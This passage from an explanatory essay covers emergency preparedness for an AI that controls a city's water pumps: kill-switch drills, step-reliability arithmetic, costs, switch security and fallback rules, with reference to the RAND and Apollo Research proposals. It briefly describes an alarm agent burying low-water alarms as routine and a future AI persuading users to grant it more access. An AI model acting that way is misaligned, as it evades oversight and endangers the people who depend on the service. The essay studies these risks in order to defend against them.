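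The tank gauge can only reveal a fault at this plant, but a warning might also come from elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels for national policymakers. At level 0, AI systems are operating normally. At level 1, researchers have seen signs of a loss of control only in experiments, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. The utility could adapt this idea. For example, if the provider reported that the same model had misbehaved at another waterworks, the utility could restrict its own AI to giving advice until somebody had found the cause.

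The utility would need a plan for when one of the two people named for a shift is ill. If it can't find two workers with a current pass, it could run the pumps on float switches for the night. That might cost $2,000, which would give managers a good reason to keep enough people qualified.

### Six steps in a row

In a study for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, RAND treated preparedness as a matter of prediction, asking how confident people should be that a response will work as planned. The night shift's response has six steps: notice the fault, decide to stop the AI, reach the switch, use it correctly, confirm that it worked and take over the pumps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

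*chance that all six succeed = p⁶*

If the team gets each step right 95 percent of the time, its chance of getting every step right is 74 percent. At 85 percent, the chance is 38 percent, although a manager who watched any single step would probably think the team was fairly good. To succeed nine times out of ten, the team would need to get each step right about 98.3 percent of the time.

The table shows what some changes would add.

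| Arrangement | Each step 95% reliable | Each step 85% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| One person, six steps | 74% | 38% |
| One person, four steps | 81% | 52% |
| Two people who can each rescue any step, with unrelated failures | 99% | 87% |
| The same two people, if half of each one's failures have a cause that affects both | 86% | 60% |
| An automatic trip that works 99% of the time, with one person to confirm and take over | 89% | 72% |

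A second trained person seems to help enormously, but much of the benefit depends on the two making mistakes for different reasons. Two colleagues who had the same instructor and are looking at the same misleading screen will often make the same mistake. The utility could reduce this risk by having one read the gauges while the other watches the screen.

Removing steps is more dependable. If the switch is on the desk, nobody has to find it. A light showing which system is controlling the pumps could largely replace the 15-minute wait for confirmation.

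The six steps of one person's response aren't independent either. A well-rested, well-trained worker tends to do all of them well, so the true figure is higher than the formula gives. But a worker who is slow to decide may then rush the rest. Without the independence assumption, six steps that each succeed 95 percent of the time could all succeed anywhere from 70 to 95 percent of the time. At 85 percent per step, the range is 10 to 85 percent. Only drills that run from the first sign of trouble to stable pumping can show where in these ranges a team falls.

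### Targets, and when to repeat a drill

In the earlier example, the taps run dry five hours after the first bad schedule. Refilling the tanks takes two hours, so the staff have 180 minutes to stop the AI and take over. Reasonable targets would be:

- a time to stop of no more than 90 minutes;
- a time to manual control of no more than 30 minutes, meaning that every tank is steady or rising and every pump is within its limits.

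This leaves an hour for a failed attempt. 90 minutes is achievable if the tank reaches half full an hour after the first bad schedule, as in the example. The gauge then sounds its alarm and disconnects the AI ten minutes later unless a worker has entered a reason not to. Confirming takes another 15 minutes, bringing the total to 85 minutes.

Thapa and colleagues propose judging AI in infrastructure partly by the delay between detection and containment. The utility should also measure the delay before detection, which made up most of the time it took to stop the system in the original example.

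The two-month interval is for periods in which nothing changes. Some changes should prompt a drill sooner:

- If the provider updates the model, staff test the switch the same day, and every night worker practises spotting a bad schedule within two weeks.
- If the AI gains a new permission, such as control of a valve, every night worker first shows that they can take that job back.
- If a screen, account or switch changes, somebody who hasn't practised recently tries the revised instruction card, and each worker repeats the cut-off drill on their next shift.

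The utility can follow the first rule only if the provider tells it about updates, so the contract has to require notice. A single waterworks may not have enough influence to get that clause. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement to get more information from AI developers, and a group of utilities buying together could try something similar.

### What RAND and Apollo Research propose

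Two published proposals deal with a much larger emergency, in which people lose control of an advanced AI system. Both are useful to the utility, but they require less of the people on duty than the reactor rules do.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that AI developers write well-defined escalation protocols, test them in regular training exercises, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It also calls on governments to create ways for developers' employees to report problems and to protect whistleblowers. This last proposal could help a lot with the decision to shut a system down, because the first person to see a problem may be a junior engineer whose manager does not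 want to hear about it.

The report's summary doesn't specify how often "regular" means or what counts as passing. Its recommendations are also mainly for governments, developers and researchers. An exercise at the provider would help the provider respond to a call at 3 am, but the night shift would still need to practice running the pumps.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, concentrate on limiting what an AI system can do in the first place. They recommend that organizations examine three things:

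- the deployment context, meaning the job the AI does and the place where it does it;
- its affordances, meaning the resources it has for affecting the world, such as internet access;
- its permissions, meaning what it is allowed to do with them.

An organization should give the AI only the tools and permissions its task requires, and reassess them at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

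A bad pump schedule would probably count as what Stix and colleagues call a deviation, a failure that causes limited harm and is easy to contain. They leave deviations out to concentrate on worse cases, but their method suits the utility well. The alarm agent needs to sort alarms, but it doesn't need permission to set any aside. Without that permission, it couldn't have filed the low-water alarms as routine. The pump AI also doesn't need to be able to run the tanks below half full. The utility could make both changes in an afternoon, and neither would depend on anyone's memory.

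Stix and colleagues focus mostly on decisions made before an emergency. They want organizations to weigh the benefits of each permission they give an AI against the loss of human oversight, and to remember that a future AI might persuade poorly informed users to give it more access. They also call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out, but their report doesn't cover the details.

They don't expect limits alone to be enough. They think economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give AI wider permissions in riskier places as it improves, and that AI could malfunction even if researchers solved the problem of giving it the right goals. If so, organizations will need people who can handle an emergency as well as rules that make one less likely.

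### Cost and lost output

Suppose the utility has 20 night workers, who each spend 20 paid hours a year on drills, manual running and tests. These costs are invented:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Staff time, 400 hours at $75 | $30,000 |
| Extra electricity while people run the pumps | $10,000 |
| A training copy of the control system | $25,000 |
| Outside check | $15,000 |
| Total | $80,000 |

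By the earlier estimate, drills prevent 0.08 dry nights a year if the AI fails seriously once every five years. Each dry night costs $2 million, so the drills save $160,000 a year, twice what the scheme costs.

The scheme's savings equal its cost if the AI fails seriously once every ten years. If it fails once every 50 years, the drills save only $16,000 a year, and the utility would do better to rely mainly on float switches and the automatic trip. The objection to the cost is reasonable if the AI is extremely reliable, but the utility won't know whether it is for a long time. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as people build AI into more systems. An organization that agrees should count the cost of coping with them as part of the price of using AI.

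Lost output matters more in a factory, where an hour of clumsy manual control can spoil a batch. Reactor operators do much of their practice on a simulator, so they don't have to disturb the plant. A chemical company could do the same and save live practice for times when production is low. But the simulator has to match the plant, because people who practise on an inaccurate copy may learn the wrong responses. For this reason, the NRC's inspectors check the simulator as well as the operators.

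### The switch as a target

Anyone who can use a kill switch can also misuse it. An attacker might stop the AI during a heatwave, disable the switch before tampering with the AI, or cause so many false alarms that staff stop believing them. Thapa and colleagues treat control as something that can pass to an adversary, and the threats they study include attacks on control relationships.

An attacker gains less by stopping the pump AI if the staff can manage without it. On the earlier figures, the expected cost of a needless stop is about $2,000 if they can run the pumps well and $402,000 if they have never done it, so practice makes the switch a much less attractive target. If losing the AI would be a disaster, an attacker could still cause one without the switch by cutting the internet link.

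The utility's switch is fairly easy to protect. It has its own wiring and no network connection, so an attacker would have to get into the control room. Staff would discover a disabled switch at the next test, which is another reason to test it often.

A provider's central switch is more dangerous, because one stolen password could cut off every customer. The provider could require two people to approve a shutdown, but this would make a legitimate shutdown harder. If each person independently has a 90 percent chance of answering at night, both will answer 81 percent of the time. If either could act alone, at least one would answer 99 percent of the time, but an attacker would need to trick or steal the password of only one person.

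The two switches should have different rules. One worker should be able to stop the AI at one waterworks, since a mistake there affects one city and the fallback limits the damage. Stopping it for every customer should take two people, with several more on call so that two are nearly always available. Restarting it at either level should require a second person's approval, because an attacker may want to turn a faulty system back on.

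### Small utilities and shared teams

A town with a tenth of the city's population might lose $200,000 if its water ran out for a night. On the same assumptions, drills would save it only $16,000 a year. But the town would still need two qualified people every night, so the scheme would cost it more than a tenth of what the city pays. A small utility that declines to pay for the full scheme may be making a sensible decision.

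Fifty such towns could share a response team. If the drills' benefits are a fair guide, the towns could together spend up to $800,000 a year on an arrangement that rescued the service as often as the drills do. With one serious failure per town every five years, the team would handle about ten a year. It could also run the drills and the outside checks.

The team can't replace the people on site. If it takes three hours to arrive, somebody in the town has to notice the problem, turn off the AI and check that the float switches are refilling the tanks. The town's workers could focus on practising those tasks and leave diagnosis, long periods of manual running and the restart to the team.

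The towns could ask the provider to update five of them first and wait a week before updating the rest, so that a faulty update wouldn't reach all 50 on the same night. They could also buy from different providers, though the team would then have more systems to learn. If many towns still lost their AI at once, float switches would give each of them time to wait for the team.

A national team might help with a fault that affects many organizations at once. Chatham House (2026) proposes giving governments' AI safety and security institutes formal mandates to respond to crises, with trigger conditions that governments set in advance. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, notes that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. China's written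 policy goes further. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

A national institute could find out why a model was failing in 50 towns and press its provider to fix it. But it would help little in the first three hours of a failure, when someone has to know which pump to start.

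### Functions that nobody can take back

Some functions may be too dangerous to give to an AI at all. Stix and colleagues say organizations should refuse certain uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. They also treat critical infrastructure as high-stakes, but they recommend assessing AI uses there case by case.

The utility could let the AI control a function only while there is a working replacement, such as trained staff, a simpler controller or a safe state. The AI's permission could expire like an operator's licence, so that if nobody has shown within the past year that the replacement works, the AI goes back to only giving advice. Managers who want to keep the AI in control would then have to show that the replacement works, which would make it harder for them to postpone drills indefinitely.

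The rule allows AI to do things that people can't, such as adjusting every pump each minute to save energy, because the replacement only has to keep the water flowing.

Even well-practiced staff can become unable to take a function back from an AI. Suppose the AI uses the pumps so efficiently that the city can grow by 30 percent without buying new ones. After ten years, even an excellent operator might be unable to supply everyone by hand, because manual operation would need more pumping capacity than the plant has. The yearly test would reveal this if the utility held it on a day of heavy demand. The utility would then have to buy another pump, which the AI's savings could help pay for.
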